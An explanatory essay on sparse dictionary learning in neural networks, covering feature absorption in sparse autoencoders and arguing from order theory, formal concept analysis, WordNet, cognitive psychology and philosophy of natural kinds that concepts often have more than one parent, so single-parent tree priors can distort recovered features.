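# Concepts with more than one parent, and sparsity priors that allow only one

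## Sparse features and why their hierarchy matters

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for describing what a neural network represents internally. When a network processes an input, such as an image or a word in a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Dictionary methods rewrite that vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection, and researchers then try to match each direction with a concept, such as French text or words that begin with S. These concepts are rarely independent. Every dog is an animal, for example, so the directions for dogs and animals should have a fixed relation, and much recent work builds such relations into the method. Most of that work gives each concept at most one parent, although many concepts have several. A whale is both a mammal and a sea creature, and neither category contains the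 other.

### Writing an activation as a sum of features

Looking for concepts in individual neurons, the entries of the activation vector, works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper suggests that the cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few concepts are present at once.

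If that is right, an activation vector x should break up as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where b is a constant offset, each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and each fᵢ is a strength that is zero or positive. The directions together form the dictionary, and each of them is an atom. The strengths on one input are the code for that input, and the atoms with a strength above zero are its support. There are usually far more atoms than neurons: for a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of up to 131,072 atoms. With that many atoms, endless different codes add up to the same x. The problem only becomes solvable because the search is for a code in which nearly every strength is zero.

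A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns the dictionary and computes the codes. It has two steps:

- encoder: f = ReLU(Ex + e), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero
- decoder: x̂ = Df + b, where the columns of the matrix D are the atoms

Training adjusts E, e, D and b to make the following loss small on average over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (cost of the active atoms)

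The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of atoms, and λ sets how heavily. The most direct penalty is the number of strengths that are not zero, known as L0. (Researchers also use L0 to mean an SAE's average count per input.) A count provides no useful gradient for training, so Bricken and colleagues penalized the sum of the strengths instead, known as L1. TopK SAEs, a later design, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths on each input.

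The sparsity penalty matters because reconstruction alone does not determine the dictionary. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) showed this in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They generated synthetic activations from features they had chosen and found dictionaries with almost no reconstruction error whose atoms matched none of those features. Choosing among codes that reconstruct the data equally well therefore requires a prior. In the Bayesian reading of the loss, the reconstruction error measures fit to the data, and the penalty is a prior over codes. Plain sparsity treats codes with fewer or weaker active atoms as more likely. This is sensible for unrelated concepts but goes wrong for a concept and its parent, as a two-atom example shows.

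### What absorption saves

The feature "dog" is a child of the feature "animal", and "animal" is its parent, because "dog" is present only when "animal" is. The reverse doesn't hold, since a cat is an animal but not a dog. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the same relation as set inclusion, where the inputs that show a dog are a subset of the inputs that show an animal.

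Suppose the network represents "animal" as a direction u and whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals as a direction v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. A dog then produces the activation u + v, and another animal produces u, ignoring whatever is special about that animal. Here are two dictionaries for this data, each with two atoms.

| Input | Activation | Code with atoms u and v | Code with atoms u and u + v |
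|---|---|---|---|
| Other animal | u | u alone: 1 active atom | u alone: 1 active atom |
| Dog | u + v | u and v: 2 active atoms | u + v alone: 1 active atom |
| No animal | 0 | none | none |

Both dictionaries rebuild every input exactly. The one on the right uses fewer active atoms, so any sparsity penalty is lower for it. But its first atom now stands for "animal other than a dog" instead of "animal", and this change doesn't affect the reconstruction error. This is called feature absorption, where a broad feature stops activating on inputs for which a narrower feature has taken over its content.

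Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, who named the phenomenon, also proved that the slide towards it is gradual. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the share of the animal direction that the dog atom has taken over. The dog atom is then v + δu, and on a dog the animal atom fires at strength 1 − δ. The total is u + v whatever δ is. If dogs turn up with probability p₁₁ and other animals with probability p₁₀, the expected L1 cost is

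p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls steadily as δ grows, from 2p₁₁ + p₁₀ with no absorption to p₁₁ + p₁₀ with full absorption. With dogs on 5% of inputs and other animals on 20%, the cost drops from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof lets the dog atom grow longer than one during absorption. If atoms must keep length one, the dog atom has to fire at √(1 + δ²) to compensate, and the penalty on a dog falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1. The reduction is smaller, but every step towards absorption still lowers the penalty. An L0 count instead stays at two until the animal atom stops firing completely, then drops to one.

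The same authors tested the argument by training small SAEs on four synthetic features. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly. When feature 1 (the child) fired only alongside feature 0 (the parent), the atom for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the atom for feature 1 became a mixture of the two. The unrelated features were unaffected. The parent's atom was partly suppressed even without strict implication. When feature 1 fired with feature 0 95% of the time and alone otherwise, the atom for feature 0 still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

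Feature splitting is a related process in which several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, in a dictionary of 512 atoms. They found three with 4,096 atoms and many more with 16,384.

Splitting is often harmless because the pieces remain easy to recognise. Absorption is a bigger problem because the broad feature fails to fire on some inputs where its concept is present. Anyone who looks only at the inputs where it fires most strongly will give it the obvious label and miss these failures.

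### The first sightings in real models

In their 2024 study, Chanin and colleagues chose to examine which letter a word begins with, because the right answer is known for every input. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for it. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the first letter directly from the activations.

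In one SAE at the model's third layer, atom 6510 looks like a feature for "starts with S". Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But it does not fire on the word "short". Atom 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Atom 1085's direction overlaps only slightly with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as atom 6510's does. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

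To test whether the model uses that contribution, the researchers set atom 1085 to zero and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. No other atom had nearly as large an effect. They then removed only the "starts with S" component from atom 1085 and repeated the test, and the effect disappeared. This rules out the possibility that atom 1085 was important for some other reason.

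Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Their measure counts a case only when the main atoms for a letter don't fire at all and one other atom clearly dominates, so the true rates are probably higher. But first letters are an unusual hierarchy, and rates measured on spelling may not carry over to concepts like dogs and animals. Absorption is a practical concern whatever its true rate, because someone who watches a "deception" feature for signs of deceptive behaviour needs it to fire on every kind of deception, including the kinds that have their own atom.

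The word "absorption" has since drifted. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for nearly the opposite outcome, in which a shared parent atom replaces the atoms of its children. They consider k children active at once, each consisting of the parent direction plus a part of its own of size α. One atom per child costs λk and leaves no error. The parent atom alone costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent alone is therefore cheaper once

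λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

which for two active children with α = 1 means a price of at least 2 per atom. With a single active child, no price is high enough. In this comparison the child atoms contain the parent direction from the outset, so what Zhang and colleagues treat as the unabsorbed case is one that Chanin and colleagues would describe as absorbed already. For the relation between a child and its parents, the original sense is the useful one.

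### Hierarchy as part of the remedy

Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not remove absorption in the 2024 study. This would be expected from the two-atom example, since the problem is that every active atom is penalized regardless of how the atoms are related. Some proposed remedies leave hierarchy out. *C²R* (2026), for instance, attributes absorption to sparsity objectives that treat each input in isolation, and adds a penalty for inconsistency across inputs. But Chanin and colleagues had already pointed to hierarchical sparse coding, where the penalty depends on which atoms sit under which, and much of the later work has taken that approach.

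The best-known example is the Matryoshka SAE. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained nested dictionaries. The first 2,048 atoms must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536, and the loss adds up the errors at every size. Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for the animal atom u but not for a dog atom. If u is silent on dogs, the small dictionary misses u + v, a squared error of 2. If u fires, the dictionary misses only v, an error of 1. Absorption, which keeps u silent on dogs, therefore adds 1 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only if the sparsity penalty for an active atom is greater than 1.

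On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active atoms per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK, a standard SAE that fixes the average number of active atoms. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, and BatchTopK explained 72%. Nesting pushes broad features ahead of narrow ones but doesn't specify which narrow feature belongs to which broad one. The synthetic data on which Bussmann and colleagues showed near-perfect recovery was also a tree, with one parent per feature.

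Absorption still occurs in current SAEs. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested them on image data in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* and separated a hard form, in which the parent does not fire, from a soft form, in which the parent fires more weakly as the child fires more strongly. Matryoshka designs and the one model with an explicit hierarchy reduced the hard form but remained prone to the soft one. The two-atom example suggests why. If a rule requires the animal atom to be active whenever the dog atom is, an animal atom at strength 0.01 satisfies it, and the dog atom can supply the rest. Absorption then no longer reduces L0, but it keeps most of its reduction in L1.

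Other models go further than nesting and assign parents explicitly. In *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), an atom may fire only if its one assigned parent fires. This rule is also a prior, because among codes that reconstruct an activation equally well, it excludes any that contain the child without that parent. In the example of dogs and animals, it restores the animal atom to the codes for dogs, from which the sparsity penalty had removed it.

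Building a hierarchy into the method also fixes its shape in advance, and there were early signs that this shape might be wrong. When Bricken and colleagues traced features for mathematical and scientific text from small dictionaries to larger ones, they found a structure "more complex than a tree", with features merging as well as splitting. They linked features whose activation similarity exceeded a threshold, so some of the merging may be an artefact of the threshold they chose. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) call a single-parent tree too restrictive a prior for organising features. An SAE with such a prior can place "whale" under "mammal" or "sea creature" but not both, and the sparsity penalty still favours codes that use fewer atoms. What happens when the method allows each feature only one parent, but some concepts have several?

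## Trees, graphs and lattices of categories

Whether a concept has one parent or several depends on which other categories are on the list. The mathematics of ordered sets makes this precise and gives a short test for whether a given list of categories fits in a tree.

### Orders, trees and graphs

A partial order ranks categories from narrow to broad using the relation "falls within", which meets three conditions. Every category falls within itself. If dogs fall within mammals and mammals fall within animals, then dogs fall within animals. If two categories each fall within the other, they are the same category. The order is partial because it can leave some pairs unranked, such as mammals and birds.

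A category's parents are the broader categories directly above it. If the categories are dog, mammal and animal, "mammal" is the parent of "dog", and "animal" is a more distant ancestor. Most of the structures below differ in how many parents a category can have.

| Structure | Rule | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | One category at the top, and exactly one parent for every other category | Dog and cat under mammal; mammal and bird under animal |
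| Forest | Several separate trees | The animal tree beside a tree of vehicles |
| Directed acyclic graph (DAG) | Links run from narrower to broader and never form a loop; any number of parents | Whale under both mammal and sea creature, with both of those under animal |
| Lattice | Any two categories have a closest common generalization and a closest common specialization | Whole numbers, multiples of 2, multiples of 3, multiples of 6 |

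In the lattice example, the closest common specialization of "multiple of 2" and "multiple of 3" is "multiple of 6", and their closest common generalization is "whole number".

A DAG may also contain shortcuts, such as a direct link from dog to animal alongside the route through mammal. Dog then has two upward links but still only one parent, because animal contains mammal. Counting links without first removing the shortcuts will overstate the number of concepts with several parents.

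Not every DAG is a lattice. Suppose a DAG has the whale and the dugong, a sea mammal that eats seagrass, directly under both "mammal" and "sea creature". They then have two common generalizations, and neither is closer than the other. Inserting "marine mammal" between the two levels gives them a single closest generalization. A lattice also needs a closest common specialization for whale and dugong, which has to be an empty category at the bottom because no animal is both. The smallest lattice that contains a given order is its Dedekind–MacNeille completion, which here consists of the original categories plus these two.

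### Nested or disjoint

The architect Christopher Alexander's essay on city planning, *A City is Not a Tree* (1965), defines a tree as a collection of sets in which, for any two sets, either one contains the other or they have no members in common. Mathematicians call such a collection laminar. Strictly, it is a forest unless a single set contains all the others.

Two sets cross, and so fail the test, when they share a member and each has a member that the other lacks. "Mammal" and "sea creature" cross because a whale is both, a dog is only a mammal, and a tuna is only a sea creature.

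Passing the test guarantees that no category has two parents. If "whale" had two, both would contain whales, so they would overlap. One would then have to contain the other, which would make the larger one an ancestor and not a parent. But a list can fail the test and still give no category two parents. If a list has only "animal", "mammal" and "sea creature", its diagram is a tree even though the last two cross, because the list has no category for their overlap. The same could happen with a learned dictionary that has atoms for mammals and sea creatures but none for whales, so a graph without double parents doesn't prove that the underlying concepts are nested.

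Alexander contrasted trees with semilattices, which are collections of sets where the overlap of any two overlapping sets also belongs to the collection. His own illustration accidentally breaks this rule by including {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} but not their overlap, {2, 3}.

The test is very restrictive, because a nested-or-disjoint family over n objects can hold at most 2n − 1 non-empty sets. The proof starts with each object in its own group and adds the larger sets in order of size. Each new set must merge at least two existing groups, because a set that took in only part of a group would cross it. Every merger reduces the number of groups by at least one, so at most n − 1 larger sets can be added. Including the n single-object sets gives 2n − 1. The lecture notes *MST, Min-cost Bounded Degree ST* prove the n − 1 bound by induction.

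In a tree of categories, any two sets must be either nested or disjoint, so n objects allow at most 2n − 1 distinct non-empty sets. Without that restriction, any combination of objects can form a set, which allows 2ⁿ − 1. The maximum for four objects is 7 sets in a tree and 15 otherwise, and for twenty objects it is 39 and 1,048,575.

Alexander took this gap as a measure of how much structure trees leave out, but most of the million possible subsets of twenty objects would be useless as categories. He acknowledged this, writing that "a garbage can is full of overlap". A method that allows overlap has to find the right overlaps among far more candidates than a method limited to trees has to consider.

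### Deriving concepts from a table

Formal concept analysis is a method for finding those overlaps in data. Rudolf Wille introduced it in 1982 in *Restructuring Lattice Theory*, hoping to improve communication between lattice theorists and the people who might use their work. Ganter and Wille later set out its mathematical foundations in full in *Formal Concept Analysis*.

The input is a table, or formal context, which records which objects have which attributes. Here is one with four animals and two attributes.

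| | Suckles its young | Lives in the sea |
|---|---|---|
| Whale | yes | yes |
| Dog | yes | no |
| Tuna | no | yes |
| Eagle | no | no |

Two operations, known as derivation operators, connect the rows and the columns. Both are usually written with a prime:

- For a set of objects A, A′ is the set of attributes that all of them have.
- For a set of attributes B, B′ is the set of objects that have all of them.

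A formal concept is a pair (A, B), where A is a set of objects called the extent and B is a set of attributes called the intent, such that A′ = B and B′ = A. This means that the intent contains every attribute the objects in A share, and the extent contains every object that has all the attributes in B. *Formal Concept Analysis as Mathematical Theory of Concepts and Concept Hierarchies* (Wille, 2005) connects this definition to the main philosophical tradition, in which a concept consists of the things that fall under it and the attributes that apply to all of them.

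One can find all the concepts by starting from each possible set of attributes B, collecting the objects B′ that have all of those attributes, and then collecting all the attributes B″ that those objects share. The pair (B′, B″) is always a concept, because applying the operators a third time gives B′ again. With two attributes, there are four sets to start from.

| Starting attributes B | Objects with all of them, B′ | Attributes those objects share, B″ | Everyday name |
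|---|---|---|---|
| none | whale, dog, tuna, eagle | none | animal |
| suckles its young | whale, dog | suckles its young | mammal |
| lives in the sea | whale, tuna | lives in the sea | sea creature |
| both | whale | both | whale |

The first row may look odd. With no attributes to satisfy, every animal qualifies, and the four animals have no attribute in common.

One concept falls within another when its extent is a subset of the other's, or equivalently when its intent includes all of the other's attributes. Under this ordering, the four concepts form a diamond, with "animal" at the top, "mammal" and "sea creature" at the sides, and "whale" at the bottom with two parents. These links follow from the table, so nobody had to specify them.

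The objects can also label the diagram, each at the smallest concept that contains it. The eagle goes at the top, the dog at "mammal", the tuna at "sea creature" and the whale at the bottom. As Ganter, Rudolph and Stumme (2019) explain, a concept's extent is then all the objects at or below it in the diagram. Their example uses airlines as objects and the regions they fly to as attributes, but the diagram is read the same way.

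The concepts of any table form a lattice (Wille's Basic Theorem). The extent of two concepts' closest common specialization is the intersection of their extents, which for "mammal" and "sea creature" contains only the whale. The union of two extents may not be an extent, so the closest common generalization may include objects that belong to neither concept. "Mammal" and "sea creature" together cover the whale, the dog and the tuna. These three have no attribute in common, so the closest concept that contains them also includes the eagle.

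This lattice has no concept containing only the dog. The dog's only attribute is that it suckles its young, and the whale does that too, so {dog}″ is {whale, dog}. Adding a column for "barks" gives the dog its own concept. It also adds an empty concept at the bottom, for barking animals that live in the sea, which brings the total to six concepts.

Removing a row can have as large an effect. Without the dog, the whale is the only animal in the table that suckles its young, and the diamond collapses into a chain from "animal" to "sea creature" to "whale". Suckling then implies living in the sea, which Wille calls an attribute implication. This one holds only because of which animals the table includes. A concept lattice describes its table exactly, so it can be misleading about the world if the table is a poor sample.

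### One double parent, or two whole classifications

The simplest case of multiple inheritance is a category with two parents. A spork, for example, is both a spoon and a fork, so it doesn't fit in a tree of cutlery, where each category has only one parent. Someone could leave it out or add a single extra link without changing the rest of the tree.

Sorting animals by both descent and habitat causes a much larger problem. Descent divides them into mammals, fish, birds and so on, while habitat divides the same animals into those of the sea, the land and fresh water. Sea creatures come from many lines of descent, and mammals live in many habitats. With so many overlaps, adding a few links to the tree of descent won't be enough to represent habitat.

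Categories can also cross without sharing a child. *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories* (Khalidi, 1998) gives the example of red things and round things. Some balls are both, fire engines are red but not round, and snowballs are round but not red. English has no single word for red round things, so a list of ordinary words would contain no category that falls under both.

Facets are classifications of the same things by different questions. Animals, for example, can be classified by descent or by habitat. Each facet can be a tree, and every animal has a place in both. Alexander's example is an orange, a watermelon, a football and a tennis ball. Sorting by use puts the two fruits together and the two balls together. Sorting by shape puts the orange with the tennis ball, as small spheres, and the watermelon with the football, as large egg-shaped objects. Each grouping forms a tree on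 its own, but the two combined do not.

Facets are independent if the answer to one question doesn't settle the answer to the other. The clearest case is Alexander's objects, which fill all four combinations of use and shape. Facets can also be partly dependent. Triangles can be classified by sides and by angles, but a triangle with three equal sides always has three acute angles.

Facets reduce the number of categories needed. Three independent facets with ten values each need only 30 categories to describe 1,000 combinations. A single tree has to apply the facets in a fixed order. If it divides animals by descent first, "sea creature" is split between branches, with sea mammals in one and sea fish in another.

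Philosophers disagree about whether the categories of science can cross like this. Khalidi argues against what he calls the hierarchic thesis, that natural categories never cross. His counterexample is parasites and insects. Fleas are both, but tapeworms are only parasites and flies are only insects. Ian Hacking accepts that some categories cross, such as poison, which overlaps with both vegetable and mineral. But he denies that poison is a "real kind", since a real kind must have an inexhaustible number of things to find out about it.

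Khalidi does not object to the weaker thesis that some self-contained systems, such as the Linnaean classification of species, contain no crossing categories. But he points out that anyone defending the claim that categories never cross within a theory can assign each counterexample to a different theory, so the claim needs an independent account of where one theory ends and another begins.

Facets have the same weakness. Any two crossing categories can be put into separate facets if someone can invent the facets afterwards. Even the spork would stop being an exception if "has a bowl" and "has prongs" became two facets of cutlery. The claim that the world consists of several trees therefore has little content unless something other than the overlaps determines the trees.

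### Blurred borders are a separate matter

A whale belongs fully to both "mammal" and "sea creature", but a tree can place it under only one of them. This problem differs from graded or fuzzy membership, which concerns where a single category ends. Seals, for example, feed in the sea but rest and breed on land, so someone might say that they belong to "sea creature" to degree 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1.

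Blurred borders and multiple parents can occur separately. Ponds shade gradually into lakes, but both can still have the single parent "body of still water". Multiples of 2 and multiples of 3 are sharply defined, yet both include 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) also lists two separate criteria for natural kinds. Kinds that overlap must be nested, and there must be no smooth transition between kinds, as there is none between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18. The philosopher John Dupré rejects both criteria, but it would be consistent to accept either one alone.

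Suppose a method spreads a child category across several parents, using weights that must add up to one. If it gives "whale" a weight of 0.5 under "mammal" and 0.5 under "sea creature", the weights could represent uncertainty about which is the single correct parent, or partial membership in each. They can't represent full membership in both, which would take two weights of 1.

### Hard cases

Some children are exactly the intersection of their parents. "Educational software" covers whatever is both software and an educational product. In the four-animal table, "whale" is another example, since the whale is the only animal with both attributes. Every child implies its parents, but in these cases the parents together also imply the child.

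Outside the table, "whale" is narrower than the intersection of "mammal" and "sea creature", because dugongs are also mammals that live in the sea. Distinguishing whales from dugongs requires a further attribute, such as a blowhole.

One of Wille's tables in formal concept analysis lists seven triangles against eight attributes. Every equilateral triangle in it is both isosceles (at least two equal sides) and acute, and neither of those categories contains the other. The table also includes a triangle with sides 2, √5 and √5, which is isosceles and acute but not equilateral. "Acute isosceles triangle" is therefore a separate concept. It is the only parent of "equilateral", and its own parents are "isosceles" and "acute". Similarly, "whale" has two parents on a list without "marine mammal" and one parent on a list that includes it.

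Neither list is wrong. In a learned dictionary, the atoms are the list, so how many parents "whale" has may depend on whether training produced an atom for marine mammals. Two dictionaries could differ on this and still agree about every animal. Adding the intermediate category doesn't remove the overlap, though, because "marine mammal" then needs two parents itself.

A word with two separate meanings can be mistaken for a concept with two parents. Another of Wille's tables, which covers 22 words for bodies of water, lists "pool", "tarn" and "lake" as natural, stagnant and constant. "Pool" is also a game. If a larger table had one row for the word and marked it as both water and a game, "water" and "game" would overlap at "pool" just as "mammal" and "sea creature" overlap at "whale".

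Every whale is both a mammal and a sea creature, whereas each use of "pool" means either water or a game. The presence of a child implies the presence of its parent, so the word "pool" is a child of neither. Giving each sense its own row removes the crossing. Khalidi describes the same move in the work of the philosopher Fred Sommers, who separated the sense of "tall" that applies to stories from the one that applies to buildings. This doesn't work for whales, because no whale is only a mammal or only a sea creature.

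One could run the same check on a network's features. An atom for "whale" should be active on inputs where the mammal and sea-creature features are both present. An atom for the word "pool" should appear with the water feature on some inputs and the game feature on others, but rarely with both. Averaging co-occurrence with each feature separately could hide this difference, so the check has to measure all three features on the same input.

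## Do human categories really cross?

The case against giving every feature a single parent has three premises:

1. Human categories do not form one tree.
2. A network trained on human data has features that share the structure of human categories.
3. A prior that forbids this structure distorts the features that a method recovers.

The argument depends on all three premises. If human categories formed a tree, a tree prior would have the right shape. If networks organised their features in their own way, the shape of human categories wouldn't matter. Even if the first two premises hold, a prior can be wrong about the structure without doing much damage. Testing premises 2 and 3 takes experiments on networks, but premise 1 is a claim about people.

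Read literally, premise 1 needs only one counterexample, and the whale is one. But a tree that fits nearly all categories might still be a good prior. So it matters how often categories cross, and whether the crossings are real or come from careless record-keeping.

### Second parents in WordNet and the Gene Ontology

WordNet is a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into entries called synsets. It links each noun synset to a broader one, called its hypernym, or parent. Koeva and Hristov (2023), in *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, found that 1,421 of the 82,114 noun synsets in WordNet 3.0 (1.7%) have more than one parent. Nearly all of these have exactly two, and the maximum is five. For example, "hydrogen" is under both "chemical element" and "gas", and "hatmaker" is under both "maker" and "merchant".

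Devitt and Vogel, in *The Topology of WordNet*, found that 2.28% of concepts in an older version of WordNet had more than one parent, counting named people as concepts too. One of their examples is the globe, which is both a sphere and a model. Another is Harley Granville-Barker, whose entry has five parents, including "actor", "critic" and "playwright".

On these numbers, WordNet is very nearly a tree. Some of the second parents are redundant. WordNet lists helium under both "noble gas" and "chemical element", although every noble gas is a chemical element. Most of the overlaps are also within a single top-level hierarchy. Devitt and Vogel found that only 689 of 74,488 synsets fall under more than one of WordNet's nine top-level hierarchies.

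But a few concepts with two parents can affect many entries if they are high enough in the hierarchy. "Person" has two parents, "organism" and "causal agent", so every kind of person, such as hatmaker, merchant or playwright, inherits both. A tree would have to cut the link between "person" and one of its parents, and every kind of person would lose that ancestor too.

The count also misses categories that cross without sharing a child, such as red things and round things, and it depends on what the editors happened to record. Devitt and Vogel describe WordNet's level of detail as largely an accident of how people produced it. They compare two Irish towns of similar size. Limerick has entries as a port city and a type of poem, but Drogheda appears only as a battle. The 2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many human categories cross.

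Biologists deliberately designed the Gene Ontology so that a term can have more than one parent. It is a standard set of terms for what the products of genes do and where in the cell they do it. The term "hexose biosynthetic process", which means making a certain type of simple sugar, has two parents, "hexose metabolic process" and "monosaccharide biosynthetic process", because biosynthesis is a type of metabolism and hexoses are a type of monosaccharide.

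Many compound terms like this one have two parents. Suppose one tree has m categories of process, another has n categories of substance, and the vocabulary contains every combination. Each combination has two parents unless its process or substance is the most general one in its tree. So (m − 1)(n − 1) of the mn terms have two parents, or 81 out of 100 if each tree has ten categories. The Gene Ontology contains only the combinations that biologists need, so its real share may be very different. Still, the calculation shows how much the share depends on the vocabulary. A dictionary of mostly simple words can look like a tree even if the concepts behind those words combine freely.

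### How people sort foods, bugs and animals

In *Food for thought*, Ross and Murphy (1999) reported seven studies of how people categorize foods. In one task, people saw the name of a food, such as a bagel, and listed categories it belonged to. About 50% of their answers were types of food, such as "grain", and 42% were occasions for eating it, such as breakfast. These figures come from the summary in *A probabilistic model of cross-categorization* (Shafto, Kemp and colleagues, 2011).

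Types and occasions cross in the strict sense. A bagel is both a bread and a breakfast food, an example from a companion study, *Induction with cross-classified categories* (Murphy and Ross, 1999). Porridge is a breakfast food but not a bread, and a dinner roll is a bread that few people eat for breakfast.

People also reason with both kinds of category. Shafto and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Heit and Rubinstein in which people inferred the properties of one animal from those of another. For anatomical properties, such as having a liver with two chambers, they relied on which animals were biologically related, and for behaviours, such as travelling in a zig-zag, they relied on how the animals lived.

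Shafto and colleagues wanted to explain how anyone learns such overlapping systems. The difficulty is that a learner doesn't know in advance which attributes go with which system. Their model, CrossCat, works out both at once. It divides the attributes into groups and then sorts the objects separately for each group. Given a table of data D, the probability of a solution is

p(s, w | D) ∝ p(s) · p(w) · p(D | s, w)

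where s is the division of the attributes into groups and w is the set of categories for each group. The terms p(s) and p(w) favour simple solutions, and p(D | s, w) favours solutions that fit the data. A rival model puts all the attributes in one group, so it can find only one system of categories.

The researchers worked through an example with eight objects and six attributes, which they had designed to contain two systems. The table gives natural logarithms of the probabilities, so totals closer to zero are better.

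| Solution | Simplicity, log p(s) + log p(w) | Fit, log p(D given s, w) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system of 2 categories | −7.78 | −34.35 | −42.13 |
| Two systems, of 3 and 2 categories | −21.54 | −19.97 | −41.51 |
| Two systems, of 3 and 4 categories | −25.12 | −18.55 | −43.67 |

The solution with two systems, one of three categories and one of two, is only about 1.9 times as probable as the single system, a difference of 0.62 in natural log probability. The model adds a second system only when the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for the added complexity.

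In the first experiment, 30 people sorted drawings of eight bugs that differed in features such as legs, tails and antennae. After each sort, the experimenter asked whether there was another way to sort them that captured something new. One set of bugs had two unrelated divisions into three groups, and people easily found both. CrossCat's predictions of how often people would produce each sort correlated with the results at 0.91, compared with 0.16 for the single-system model. Another set had only one good division. Two-thirds of the participants produced it, more than twice as many as produced any other sort, so people didn't find crossing systems in every set.

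However, the experimenter had introduced the task by explaining that foods can be sorted by type or by meal. The experiment shows that people easily find crossing categories when asked for them. Ross and Murphy's listing task is better evidence that people use such categories without a prompt.

In the second experiment, 25 students sorted the names of 22 animals and 13 musical instruments. From a table of the animals' attributes, CrossCat had found three systems: one of biological groups such as mammals and birds, a roughly ecological one of land, water and air predators and their prey, and one for leftover attributes. Its predictions of which animals people would group together had a correlation of 0.71 with their actual groupings, compared with 0.48 for the single-system model. For instruments, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.83. The animal result also relies on a table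 based on one person's answers.

The sorts are evidence against trees. One division of the bugs put numbers 1 and 2 together, and the other put 1, 4 and 7 together. These two groups share bug 1 and neither contains the other, so no tree can include both. CrossCat's better fit than the single-system model isn't evidence against trees, because that model allows only one flat set of groups, while a tree can also have groups inside groups.

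A 2008 model by Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum, two of the researchers behind CrossCat, compared trees with other structures. According to MIT News, it finds the best tree, ring, linear order and so on for a set of data, then selects the one that represents the data best. It selected a tree for animals and a ring for colours. On a ring, neighbouring colours form overlapping groups, so orange goes with both red and yellow, though red and yellow are further apart.

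The model's choice of a tree for animals is evidence for trees, but it has two limits. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016) point out that the model selects only from the forms its designers supply. It also fits a single structure to all the attributes together, so it could not have given animals one structure by descent and another by habitat, which is close to what CrossCat found.

How well a tree fits also seems to depend on the domain. Hampton (2009) studied how strongly people felt that things belonged to each of two contrasting categories. The two degrees of membership tended to add up to more than 1 for artefacts, which suggests that the categories overlap, and to less than 1 for biological kinds, which suggests gaps between them. A tree prior should therefore do less harm to features for species than to features for tools.

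### Must natural kinds form a hierarchy?

Some philosophers hold that natural kinds, the categories that match real divisions in the world, form a hierarchy. Havstad (2020), in *Complexity Begets Crosscutting, Dooms Hierarchy*, counts Richmond Thomason (1969) among them. Breakfast foods may cross with breads without contradicting this view, because nobody expects "breakfast food" to be a natural kind.

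Thomason modelled kinds with lattices. *Natural kind semantics for a classical essentialist theory of kinds* criticises this approach and replaces it with one based on Wille's concept lattices. Lattices in general allow several parents, so the ban on crossing is an assumption about kinds added to the mathematics.

Other claims depend on that assumption. Khalidi connects it to the idea that each area of inquiry has one best classification, and to an influential argument that every natural kind has its own essence. But the assumption has many counterexamples besides parasites and insects. "Larva" and "pupa" cut across insect species, "solid", "liquid" and "gas" across the chemical elements, and "acid" and "base" across organic and inorganic compounds.

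Hacking denies that poison is a real kind, which is plausible because poisons have little in common except that they can kill. The same argument doesn't work for parasites. Khalidi notes that biologists have discovered things about parasites that were never part of the definition, such as what triggers each stage of their development.

Khalidi argues that categories cross because different sciences have different interests. Zoologists classify animals by descent, while parasitologists care about how organisms live off one another. A defender of hierarchy could still argue that each science has a single tree, so it helps to distinguish crossing between two taxonomies from crossing within one, as the philosopher Emma Tobin did in 2010. Havstad argues that categories cross even within one discipline. Her example is nuclear receptors, a group of proteins that help control which genes are active.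 Scientists in the same field classify them in three equally legitimate ways, and these classifications cross.

The psychologist Frank Keil concluded from experiments on how children learn words that a ban on crossing is "a constraint on human cognition". His claim is about which things a word can sensibly apply to, not which things it is true of, so it doesn't contradict premise 1, though it sounds as if it does. For example, it makes sense to ask whether a snowball is red, even though the answer is no. "Red" and "round" therefore don't cross in Keil's sense, because both words make sense for snowballs, fire engines and balls, but the set of red things still crosses the set of round things. Khalidi uses this distinction to argue that Keil's evidence doesn't support the hierarchy of kinds. The evidence doesn't support a tree prior either, since a feature for "red" should be active when something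 is red, not whenever it makes sense to ask if it is.

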